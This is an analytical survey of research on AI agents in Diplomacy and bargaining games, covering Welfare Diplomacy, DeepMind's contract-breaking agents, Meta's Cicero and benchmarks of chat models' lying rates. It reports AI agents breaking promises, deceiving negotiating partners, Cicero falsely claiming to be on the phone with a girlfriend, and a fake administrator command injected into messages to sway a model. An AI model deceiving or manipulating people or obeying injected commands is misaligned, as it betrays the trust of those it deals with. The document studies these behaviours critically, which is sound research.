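
To show that rational players could disarm, the team analysed a small map with at least six players. Each player starts with one unit on a home centre, next to a neutral centre they can claim on the first turn. The neutral centres all border one another. In the proposed equilibrium, each player claims their neutral centre, waits until an agreed year *k* and then disbands all their units. If a player breaks the plan, the others rearm and take that player's centres.

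A player with two centres and one unit earns 1 point a year, and after disarming earns 2. If the game lasts *T* years and everyone disarms in the winter of year *k*, each player's total is 2*T* − *k* + 1. In a ten-year game, disarming in the first winter gives everyone 20 points, while waiting until the last winter gives them 11. Both plans are Nash equilibria. Disarming early is better for all the players but harder to sustain, because the others must rebuild their forces and coordinate them against an attacker. If everybody stays armed until the end, they can easily punish a player who disarms too soon by occupying the empty centres.

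The plan fails only if the players agree to disarm two years before the end, which is the eighth year of a ten-year game. A cheat builds a second unit that winter instead and earns nothing. In the ninth year the cheat can take two undefended centres and disband one unit, earning 3 points, and in the tenth disband the other and earn 4. That makes 7 points over the three years, against 6 for keeping the agreement. If the agreed date were the ninth year, the cheat would earn nothing that year and at most 4 in the tenth, which only equals the honest total. If it were earlier than the eighth, the other players would have time to retaliate. The known ending is therefore less damaging here than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because an attacker gives up points at first and needs time to come out ahead.

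One weakness in the argument is that players who rearm to punish a cheat also lose points, because they give up welfare. The team acknowledge that these players might prefer not to carry out the threat. The plan is a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be subgame-perfect, which would require every threat to be worth carrying out when the time comes.

A variation on the map creates a bargaining problem, because two players border the same neutral centre and only one can have it. After disarmament, the player who gets it earns 2 points a year and the other earns 1. Either allocation can be a stable and efficient equilibrium, but if both players keep trying to enter the province, neither gets it. These results are proved for small maps, and it is only a conjecture that the full board has similar equilibria.

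### What the language models did

Mukobi and colleagues then had language models play on the full board. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude Instant 1.2, and Meta's Llama 2. In each game, the same model played all seven powers. Games lasted ten years unless the experiment varied their length. Each turn had three rounds of messages, and each condition had five runs.

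They measured cooperation by Nash welfare, the product of the players' payoffs. If two players share 6 points, their Nash welfare is 9 when they get 3 each, 5 when they get 5 and 1, and 0 when one gets all 6. A high value means everybody did reasonably well. The team multiplied the seven powers' welfare points per year and took the seventh root to put the result on the scale of a single player's payoff. To set an upper limit, they programmed the powers to divide the 34 centres peacefully, five each except for Italy's four, and to disband all their units in the first winter. This gave about 4.84 points a year.

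GPT-4 came closest to this limit. Claude 2.0 also beat a policy of random moves, but many of the models did no better than that policy. GPT-4 usually claimed neutral centres, soon began to disband its units and did not rearm. Nash welfare dropped substantially when the team turned off messaging, and it tended to rise with more rounds of messages.

To compare Welfare Diplomacy with the standard game, the team counted stolen centres, which are centres that one player captured from another. Agents stole far more centres in standard Diplomacy, across games of several lengths. GPT-4's messages and private reasoning also differed between the two games. In the standard game, its agents planned with one player to attack another, and Austria told Russia it would leave a border province demilitarised while using it as a base for an attack. The team found no such plans in the five welfare games they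 read. Even so, they judged that GPT-4 fought much less in the standard game than human players typically do.

The peace was easy to exploit. Exploitability is how much a player or coalition can gain by departing from the strategy everyone else is following. In a Nash equilibrium, no single player can gain this way. Exploitability is too hard to compute exactly on the full board, so the team built an attacker and measured its gain. The attacker starts by playing like the peaceful GPT-4 agent. Once the other powers have ten or fewer units in total, or three years have passed, it switches to a program trained by reinforcement learning to win standard Diplomacy without messages. When it has more than ten centres, or only two years remain, it switches back to the GPT-4 agent to disband its units and collect welfare points.

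A single agent could gain by attacking. The other agents often failed to defend themselves or to organise a response. After Russia had captured all of Turkey's centres, Turkey still described itself in its private reasoning as "optimistic about our collective commitment to peace and welfare". The size of the gain is uncertain, since the team ran one game for each of five attacking countries and reported the best result, which favours a lucky game. The measured gain was smaller with two attackers. They had to share the captured centres, and the measure counts only the less successful member of a coalition.

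The models therefore reached high welfare without the threat of punishment that sustains the theoretical equilibrium. Diplomacy players whom the team consulted expected people to form more stable alliances than in the standard game and to disband heavily toward the end, but thought it extremely unlikely that all seven would agree early and never deviate. Although none of them had yet played the variant, their prediction suggests that the models' early disarmament came from trusting habits as well as from the score.

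### How much of the peace came from the score?

In the experiment, the same models fought less under one set of rules and instructions than under another. Several other things changed along with the scoring rule, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

A spare army doesn't lower a player's score in standard Diplomacy, but in Welfare Diplomacy it lowers it by one point every year. Players who disband their armies cannot steal centres, so a low count of stolen centres partly reflects how few units remain. The new rules do reduce stealing in this way, but the low count doesn't show that an agent with an army would leave an undefended neighbour alone.

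Welfare Diplomacy also ends on a known date, while standard Diplomacy normally continues until someone wins or the survivors agree to a draw. This difference probably matters less in the experiment than it would under the normal rules, because the team ran both versions for set lengths and the prompt for both gave the number of years left.

The biggest problem with comparing the two games is that their prompts differed in more than the scoring rule. For Welfare Diplomacy, the team described points as an investment in the welfare of the power's citizens and told the model to maximise its own points without trying to outscore the other powers. They also warned that a power needs some military strength, but suggested that one with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband its units. For the standard game, they removed these instructions and named the game without giving any objective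 or scoring rule. The models therefore presumably relied on what they had read about Diplomacy, a game well known for its betrayals.

Mukobi and colleagues tested changes to the welfare prompt. Their code includes versions that leave out the advice about the trade-off or rename welfare points "oppression points". They ran the full set of tests only on Claude Instant 1.2, which had the lowest Nash welfare of all the models. Some changes improved its result, though never to the level of random play. Because this model barely cooperated to begin with, its results can't establish whether the wording caused GPT-4 to cooperate. On larger models, they tried only some of the changes and found that welfare stayed the same or fell.

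The wording of the prompt can greatly change how a model plays, even when the rules and scoring stay fixed. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time in the standard game, but only 24.1% of the time with a prompt that called for all-out attack and stated that holding never wins. Another small model, Devstral-Small, won 9 out of 10 games as France with the aggressive prompt, up from 3 out of 10 with the original. Ten games is a small sample, but the difference is large enough that comparisons of scoring rules need to keep the prompt's tone constant.

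The square-root rule that Mukobi and colleagues rejected would better isolate the effect of scoring. It gives players a reason to avoid risky fights but does not reward them for disbanding units, so the standard and modified games could have the same units, length and prompt, except for the sentence that states the score. If agents still took fewer centres from each other in the modified game, the score would be the likely cause.

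Researchers have since reused Welfare Diplomacy for other purposes. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes it among six games that test how well language models plan, reason about others and work in teams. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) uses it to study how translation errors affect negotiation. In that study, gemma-4-31B played all seven powers in four-year games, with five runs of each set-up. When all the players wrote in English, welfare was high and conflicts were few. Nash welfare was lower when they could not communicate or exchanged random messages, which supports the earlier finding that talk helps. When a translation system connected two language groups, it sometimes turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these errors tended to have more conflicts (a correlation of 0.34).

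This partly extends the peaceful result to a 2026 model. Mohammed and colleagues report no games under standard scoring and no test with an exploiter, and four years would give an attacker little time to rearm and profit. The evidence that Welfare Diplomacy produces less conflict than the standard game still comes from 2023 models.

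## Do agents that play Diplomacy to win learn to lie?

A Diplomacy player who breaks a promise at the right moment can turn a shared result into a win. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at Google's DeepMind measured how much this is worth to an AI agent (*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, 2022). They started with an agent that plays without messages, trained first to imitate human games and then through reinforcement learning. One of its neural networks suggests moves and another estimates each power's chance of winning. The team froze both networks to keep the agents' skill the same, then added different ways of making and keeping agreements.

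### What a broken contract is worth

These agents negotiate through formal contracts that cover only the next turn. Under the simpler protocol, Mutual Proposal, the only contract is a peace agreement, which bars each party from attacking the other's units or supply centres or helping anyone else do so. It takes effect if both parties propose it. Under the second protocol, Propose-Choose, each agent can offer every other agent a contract that fixes all the orders both of them will give. Each agent then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one. An agent that offers a contract that mostly benefits itself will probably lose its partner to a better offer.

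An agent judges a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. It looks for deals that score well on the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two parties' gains over having no deal. When contracts were binding, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that did not negotiate under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under the Mutual Proposal protocol.

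The team then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then chooses its moves as if it had agreed to nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract and looks for the best reply, which may be to attack that partner. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

The honest agents in this test were unusually easy to exploit because they kept signing contracts with agents that had already cheated them. The result therefore shows how much an agent gains by cheating players who never react to betrayal.

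### When the victims react

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent that do react to broken contracts. A Binary Negotiator refuses all further contracts with an agent that has broken one. A Sanctioning Agent keeps its own contracts but spends the rest of the game trying to hurt the cheat. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, call this agent "an opponent with a grudge". It scores each move by its own chance of winning minus the cheat's. This is the difference score from the prisoner's dilemma, applied to one opponent.

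Conditional Deviators lost much of their advantage against Binary Negotiators, although they could still outperform them when there were few Deviators in the game. Sanctioning Agents were a stronger defence. When they outnumbered the Deviators, they won much more often than the Deviators did.

An agent that breaks contracts can adapt to this by choosing when to break them. The team therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. They searched for the thresholds at which it won most often against six Sanctioning Agents. With strict enough thresholds, the agent never breaks a contract, so the search could have produced a completely honest agent.

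The best Learned Deviator honoured 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. On average, it first broke a contract around turn 82 of about 101 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose. It won a little over half of the games in which it broke a contract, though it waited for positions where its opponents were already weak. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

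The Learned Deviator won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. If every game had a single winner, a 1.7% advantage would mean winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Some of this could be luck, because the team compared many pairs of thresholds, with more than 40,000 games for each, and chance alone can shift such a ratio by 2% or 3% over 40,000 games.

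Honesty here depends on the other players being willing to punish. A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its own chance of winning to lower someone else's, so it may do better to leave the punishing to others. The team found that a population of these agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one, and that learning agents might gradually stop punishing or start cheating. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, could help.

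The experiment shows what a winning score rewards, but it doesn't show an agent discovering deceit for itself. The programmers supplied the option of breaking contracts, and the search adjusted only two numbers.

### How Cicero decides what to say

Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, negotiates with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that decides what Cicero should do, a language model that writes messages to fit the plan, and filters that discard bad messages.

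The language model was trained on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. It learned to predict each message from the board, the conversation so far and an "intent", meaning a set of orders for the sender and the recipient. Human players sometimes lie, so the orders they went on to give did not always match their messages. The team therefore labelled each message with the orders an honest player would probably have meant, as predicted by a model trained only on cases where an automatic lie detector had judged the player truthful. This taught the language model to write messages that matched the orders it was given.

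During a game, the planner supplies the orders that Cicero intends to give. It also picks a move for the message's recipient, choosing the one that is best for Cicero among those the recipient is likely to accept. Experts checked unfiltered messages in 126 situations and judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that had seen neither the intended moves nor the board.

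The planner also has to predict what the other players will do. It assumes that each of them wants a high score but tends to play as people do. If *u* is the expected value of a player's strategy, the planner assumes that the player maximises

*u* − *λD*,

where *D* measures how far the strategy departs from the way humans play after the same conversation, and *λ* sets how much that departure matters. When Cicero chooses its own move *a*, it maximises

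*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*),

where *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human would make that move after the same conversation. Cicero uses a smaller *λ* for itself than for the other players, only 0.003, so it expects them to follow the conversation more closely than it does.

Suppose a person in Cicero's position would keep a promise with probability 0.9 and make a particular treacherous move with probability 0.01. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 4.5, and multiplying by 0.003 gives 0.0135. If *u* is measured as a share of the pot, Cicero would choose the treacherous move once it was worth about 1.4% of the pot more than keeping the promise. The estimate of *u* comes from a model whose input includes the board but not the conversation, so it leaves out the victim's anger. Cicero therefore has a weak reason to keep a promise, and its calculation doesn't explicitly include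 the later consequences of breaking one.

The game score directly trained only Cicero's planning side, which learned to estimate the value of positions by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. The language model imitated people and received no reward for winning. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) state in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the experimental games ended after the game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring, which can reward taking centres from an ally even without a solo win.

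The score can still affect which messages Cicero sends, because one filter removes messages that would lower the expected value of its planned move. This mainly stops Cicero from telling a victim about an attack. Another filter promotes honesty by removing messages that contradict the plan, but in a test it caught only 65% of the messages it should have removed.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people who did not know it was an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the pot, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

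### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this, based on transcripts of its games. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack.

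Cicero also broke agreements. It agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

Cicero could have broken these agreements without lying when it made them. It recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. It can therefore promise England a move that it plans to make, then change the plan after a message from Germany. Nothing in its design requires it to warn England of the change.

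Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero reassured England after it had planned the attack with Germany. That order of events makes this the most damaging example, but it doesn't prove that Cicero planned to deceive. The plan may have changed more than once, since Cicero recalculated it between the two conversations. The promise may also have concerned a later turn. Cicero's intents for later turns come from a model that imitates people, so such a promise need not match anything the planner has chosen. Or the filter may have missed a message that contradicted the plan. The orders Cicero was planning when it wrote to England would help decide between these explanations, but a transcript of messages and moves doesn't include them.

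The two sides also mean different things by honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to make each message agree with Cicero's current plan, so a promise is a forecast of its next move. A human partner takes the promise as a commitment and expects to be told if it no longer holds. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. A system that regularly makes promises it is free to abandon can meet that definition even if every promise was accurate when sent. If deception instead means causing a false belief in order to gain by it, the transcripts are stronger evidence of betrayal than of deception.

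One of Cicero's lies was unrelated to its moves. After its infrastructure failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The lie more likely came from imitation, since the language model had learned from people who might truthfully give such an excuse.

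Some evidence also suggests that lying hurt Cicero's results. Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, based on an interview with Noam Brown of the Cicero team, reports that early versions deceived more and played quite poorly, and that they did much better once the team added filters to reduce lying. The article gives no figures, and filters that catch contradictions may also remove confused messages, so the improvement may not come entirely from reduced lying. Brown also said that Cicero still leaves out information strategically, for example when it is planning an attack.

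### Counting broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu, et al., 2024) compared Cicero's conduct with that of people over 24 games and 27,665 messages. Two to four people played in each game, and Cicero controlled the remaining powers. The players knew they faced AI agents. Before each negotiation, they entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they thought were lies.

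A program extracted the moves promised in each message and compared them with the sender's final orders. Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. The team counted any unmentioned change of plan as a broken commitment, so Cicero's figure includes innocent changes of plan.

These figures only weakly support the view that Cicero is no worse than the people it plays. Only 51% of the messages the program flagged were broken commitments, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also looked only for promised moves, so it could not detect a false offer of a long-term alliance, which a human playing Italy used to deceive Turkey in one game. Cicero also sent more messages, about 205 per power in each game compared with 107 for a human player. Counting messages to all recipients, the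 program flagged almost the same number of broken commitments per game for each, about 1.3 for a power Cicero controlled and 1.4 for a human player.

Players, however, suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero but only 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, and they correctly identified only five lies among the 2,276 messages that people sent one another. People admitted to telling 318 lies, 273 of them to Cicero. Per message, they lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge, which would make it a safe target, like the honest agents in DeepMind's experiment.

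Cicero was also less persuasive than people. The team counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient carried it out and had not already planned to. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Even so, Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

Cicero's strength seems to come from its moves rather than its messages. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, three of the seven powers could communicate. In some games they could write freely, in others they could discuss only moves, and in the rest the system replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Compared with random messages, the best kind of communication added 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's victories are therefore poor evidence that deception helps an agent win, since communication of any kind contributed little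 to them.

### Language models without Diplomacy training

The benchmark *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports how often four general-purpose chat models broke their promises while playing France in eight games each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out promises from the messages, and another judged whether the next set of orders fulfilled them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. The table shows the rate for each type of promise.

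| Model | To stay neutral | Not to attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy, Paech and their co-authors, who built the benchmark, suggest that the models understand which promises would hurt their position if kept. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing something else or nothing. To support an ally's unit, it must write the right order for the right province, and the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. Mistral-Small, which often left its units where they were, broke 78.1% of its promises to join an attack. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so these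 figures include mistakes as well as deliberate betrayals.

Broken promises not to attack are better evidence of betrayal, because a model usually has to act to break them. The models do differ on this measure, as Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of these promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 18.9%. These figures are still approximate, because three GPT-4o judges agreed 84% of the time in a check on 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

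The benchmark also tested whether lying works. The experimenters had every other power regard Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use. Mistral-Small played every power that Turkey tried to persuade. Lies and sincere apologies both improved relations more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command, inserted into Turkey's messages, worked 31% of the time. These results show how gullible one small model was, but not whether the other models would choose to deceive it, since the experimenters told them to lie.

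Stories from public matches in 2025 attracted more attention than these measurements. The most successful models learned to lie and betray, according to the subtitle of Duffy's article in Every's *AI Diplomacy*, which presents matches among 18 language models. In a launch note on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, the makers call OpenAI's o3 a master manipulator that lied its way to victory and say Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when losing. Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* reports that o3 maintained false alliances for more than 40 turns.

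These are accounts of memorable games, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* tracked the promises of four models, but not those of o3 or Claude 4 Opus. The benchmark results also make o3's success look less dependent on deceit. When the models could not communicate, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points of game score. When they could negotiate, it won by 0.65 points, a lead that could easily be chance. The experimenters had suspected that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from negotiating. Neither explanation suggests that o3 owed its lead to manipulation.

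### Is it the score or the model?

Nobody had trained the chat models on Diplomacy scores, so the differences between them must come mostly from their earlier training and from how each interprets the situation. Claude 4 Opus and o3 reportedly behaved in opposite ways under the same rules. Kimi-K2 broke non-aggression promises more than twice as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash, although both played the same country in the same benchmark.

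It is less clear whether stronger players break more promises. The two strongest players in *Democratizing Diplomacy* were o3 and Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2 had the highest rate of broken promises of the four models tracked, but four models are too few to establish a connection. In a typical match, o3 built up a large military while staying on good terms with the other players, but the benchmark does not include a count of its broken promises.

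Studies of successful human negotiation leave the question open. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and paying compliments. All eight correlated with larger gains in supply centres, most strongly discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). But the labels don't distinguish sincere friendliness from the friendliness of a player about to attack, and players in a strong position may have more to talk about.

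The same team trained language models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the sender's number of centres rose. The models' style became more human, but the team did not test whether the models won more games or told more lies. Selecting messages this way could teach a model to lie without anybody intending it. If a false promise helped a player capture a centre, it would go into the training data as an example of good negotiation.

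Kramár and colleagues still provide the clearest evidence of what the score itself rewards. Agents playing to win did best by betraying often when their victims kept trusting them, and very rarely when their victims punished betrayal. A designer who wants honest play therefore has to consider the opponents as well as the scoring rule. Under the same score, an agent could learn to cheat constantly if trained against forgiving partners, or to keep nearly all its promises if trained against partners who retaliate.

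Nobody has run the corresponding experiment with language models. It would train copies of one model on Diplomacy under different scoring rules, against some opponents that remember betrayals and others that don't, and count the promises each copy breaks. Without it, researchers can't attribute chat models' high rates of broken promises to the scoring rules, and they can infer little from an honest model's record about how it would play after being trained to win.

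## What do negotiating agents learn when paid only for their own deal?

Researchers have trained simple agents to bargain under different scoring rules and compared how they negotiate. In the usual design, two agents divide a set of items. Each is given its own values for the items but cannot see the other's. An agent's score is the value of the items it gets, and both score zero if they fail to agree. Both agents therefore gain from a deal, but each gains more by getting a larger share.

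Some tasks replace the zero with a fallback value, which negotiators call a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark built from business-school exercises, count only what an agent gains beyond its fallback. If a deal is worth *u<sub>i</sub>* to agent *i* and its fallback is worth *b<sub>i</sub>*, the two agents' gains add up to a "pie", and agent 1's share is

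(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>) / [(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>) + (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)].

Suppose a seller has another offer of $100 and a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere for $140. A deal at any price in between creates $40 of value to split, called the pie. At a price of $125, the seller gets $25 of it, or 62.5%. When price is the only issue, the agents can only divide a fixed pie. When they also have to settle a start date or a location, they can enlarge the pie if each concedes on the issues that matter less to them.

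### When hiding a preference pays

Suppose A and B are dividing a hat, a book and a ball. A says how much it values each item, and B believes it. B then proposes the split that maximizes the product of the two agents' values for their shares. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which DeepMind's Diplomacy agents used to judge contracts.

| | Hat | Book | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's true values | 7 | 3 | 0 |
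| The values A claims | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B's values | 0 | 4 | 6 |

If A tells the truth, B offers A the hat and keeps the book and the ball, because the product of their scores is then 7 × 10 = 70, compared with 10 × 6 = 60 if A also gets the book. If A pretends to want the ball, those products appear to be 4 × 10 = 40 and 7 × 6 = 42, so B gives A the book too and keeps only the ball. The lie raises A's true score from 7 to 10 and lowers B's from 10 to 6.

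If A is scored on its own items, the lie gains it 3 points. If A is scored on the joint total, the lie loses it 1 point, because the total falls from 17 to 16. If A's score is its own points plus *w* times B's points, honesty scores higher once *w* is above 3/4. If A is scored on its lead over B, the lie gains it 7 points, moving it from 3 behind to 4 ahead. All of these results assume that B believes A.

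### Agents trained on their own points

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a Facebook study, trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. An agent first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It then used reinforcement learning to raise its own score in conversations with a fixed copy of the imitator. Some agents also had a planner, which simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages and picked the message with the highest expected score.

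Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later "compromised" by conceding it. In one conversation, an agent with both the training and the planner valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It first asked for the hats and all four books, then gave up the books. Its human partner accepted, and the agent got the full 10 points while the human got 6. The researchers conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

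The evidence for this is thin because the paper gives examples but no rate. An agent that opens with a big demand and then retreats would produce the same pattern, even if it had learned nothing about its partner's beliefs. The feint in this conversation may have stopped the human from asking for one of the hats, but it didn't reduce the joint total. The hats were worth only 2 points each to the human, so no other split would have produced more than 16 points.

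Training an agent on its own points also worked much better against the imitator than against people. The agent with both the training and the planner averaged 8.3 points against the imitator, which averaged 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.6, slightly less than the plain imitator's 4.7 against people. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but only 57% of its conversations with people ended in one. People often preferred zero points to giving in to an agent that kept repeating its demand. The agent had trained with a partner that gave in more easily, so it had little chance to learn that people would refuse.

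In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) compared two training rewards in the same game. They rewarded "selfish" agents for their own items and "prosocial" agents for the sum of both agents' scores. The agents began with no language and, depending on the condition, could exchange binding proposals, strings of symbols with no preset meaning, both or neither. The number of turns varied at random so that neither agent could wait for a known last turn and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

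Selfish agents bargained well with binding proposals. They compromised as the talks went on, and each got a little over half of the value available to it. When they had only the symbols, they mostly repeated a single one, and pairs reached 75% of the highest possible joint score. Prosocial pairs using the same symbols reached 99%. A classifier trained to guess each agent's private values from the messages was right 21% and 25% of the time for the two selfish agents, where chance was 20%. For prosocial pairs, it was right 26% of the time for the agent that moved first and 81% for the other. The second prosocial agent had learned to report its values to the first, which had learned to use them.

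The selfish agents in this experiment did not learn to lie because their symbols never acquired a meaning. Lewis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, started with a language that people already understood and tended to believe. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, although the studies also differ in other ways. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents might learn to communicate usefully if they met repeatedly and could punish false messages.

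Training agents to be prosocial, by rewarding them for joint value, made them easy to exploit. In another experiment, a selfish agent trained with a community of ten partners, five of them prosocial, and negotiated using only proposals. When it moved first and could not tell its partners apart, it got 82% of its maximum score from the prosocial ones, and practically all of it when it could identify them.

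### Greedy and hostile players in a group

Later studies mostly give a ready-made language model an objective in its prompt. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 playing all six parties in a dispute over a project such as an airport. The parties have to settle five issues. Each party has a secret score for every deal, up to 100 points, and a minimum score it should accept. In the basic game, a deal passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and a funder with a veto. About 55 of the 720 possible deals qualify.

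The team told compromising agents to prefer any acceptable deal to none and to accommodate the others. They told greedy agents to maximise their own score while still aiming for a deal. They told a saboteur to wreck the talks or, if a deal looked likely, to get as much as it could. They also told it to isolate one party by pushing for terms that party would oppose. Each party's score for a given deal stayed the same throughout.

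| Objectives | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| All six compromising | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| One saboteur, free to choose its target | 63% |
| One saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| A greedy proposer | 27% |

With 20 runs for each version, the middle four rows are too close to rank. The greedy proposer did the most damage because the proposer makes the final offer. When the talks succeeded, the final deal sometimes gave the greedy party too much and left the others with less. Lewis and colleagues' agents faced a similar trade-off when negotiating with people, getting better terms but fewer deals. When a saboteur was assigned a target, that target also scored lower in the final deal, especially if the saboteur's preferences matched those of the proposer and the funder.

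These prompts changed more than the objective. The cooperative instructions, as printed in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), also include directions to empathise, listen actively and stay flexible. Some of the drop in agreement could therefore come from a change in negotiating style. The main measures cover only deals and scores, so they can't show whether greedy agents lied more than compromising ones.

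### Counting lies separately from deals

*PieArena* measures lying. Zhu and colleagues had 13 language models bargain with each other in three exercises: the price of an emergency tree removal, a licence for a health product, and a job offer with seven issues. They scored each model on its share of the deal's value and separately on its conduct. They did not train the models, so any differences come from the models' earlier training and from the prompts.

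Some of these models bargain at least as well as trained people. In a property sale, GPT-5 won an average of 60.3% of the bargaining surplus against students finishing an MBA negotiation course. In the seven-issue job negotiation, the students won 53.8%, which is too close to half to establish a reliable lead from 40 negotiations.

The table shows seven of the models, with results pooled over the three exercises. "Valid output" means the model gave its final answer in the required format. The reputation score is a judgement of how the model came across.

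| Model | Share of pie | Lie rate | Correct calculations | Valid output | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 22.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 0.641 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.7% | 39.9% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 0.637 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% | 26.8% | 83.0% | 68.3% | 0.632 |
| Grok-4 | 52.1% | 11.3% | 93.5% | 100% | 0.612 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% | 33.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 32.9% | 5.4% | 98.6% | 0.626 |
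| Grok-3-mini | 44.9% | 5.8% | 80.6% | 100% | 0.564 |

All 13 models usually respected their fallback value, refusing worse deals at least 95% of the time.

Lying seems to have helped very little. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a one-unit rise in the gap between two models' lie rates goes with 3.23 percentage points more of the pie. If one unit is the distance between never lying and always lying, as the rates in the table suggest, the gap between Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-3-mini would correspond to about one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues call the link between lying and winning a bigger share strong. It is clear in the data, but it is tiny and doesn't establish that the lies caused the gain. Grok-4 lied a third as often as GPT-5.2 and took slightly more of the pie.

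The type of bargain seems to matter more. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in the two exercises with several issues and 46.8% in the exercise where only the price was at stake. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 23.3% and 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check, and that a negotiator haggling over a price has little else to argue with. The result also fits the theory of cheap talk, since two agents dividing a fixed amount have no reason to tell each other the truth. But Gemini-3-Pro didn't follow the pattern, with a lie rate of 24.0% in the price exercise and 39.9% overall.

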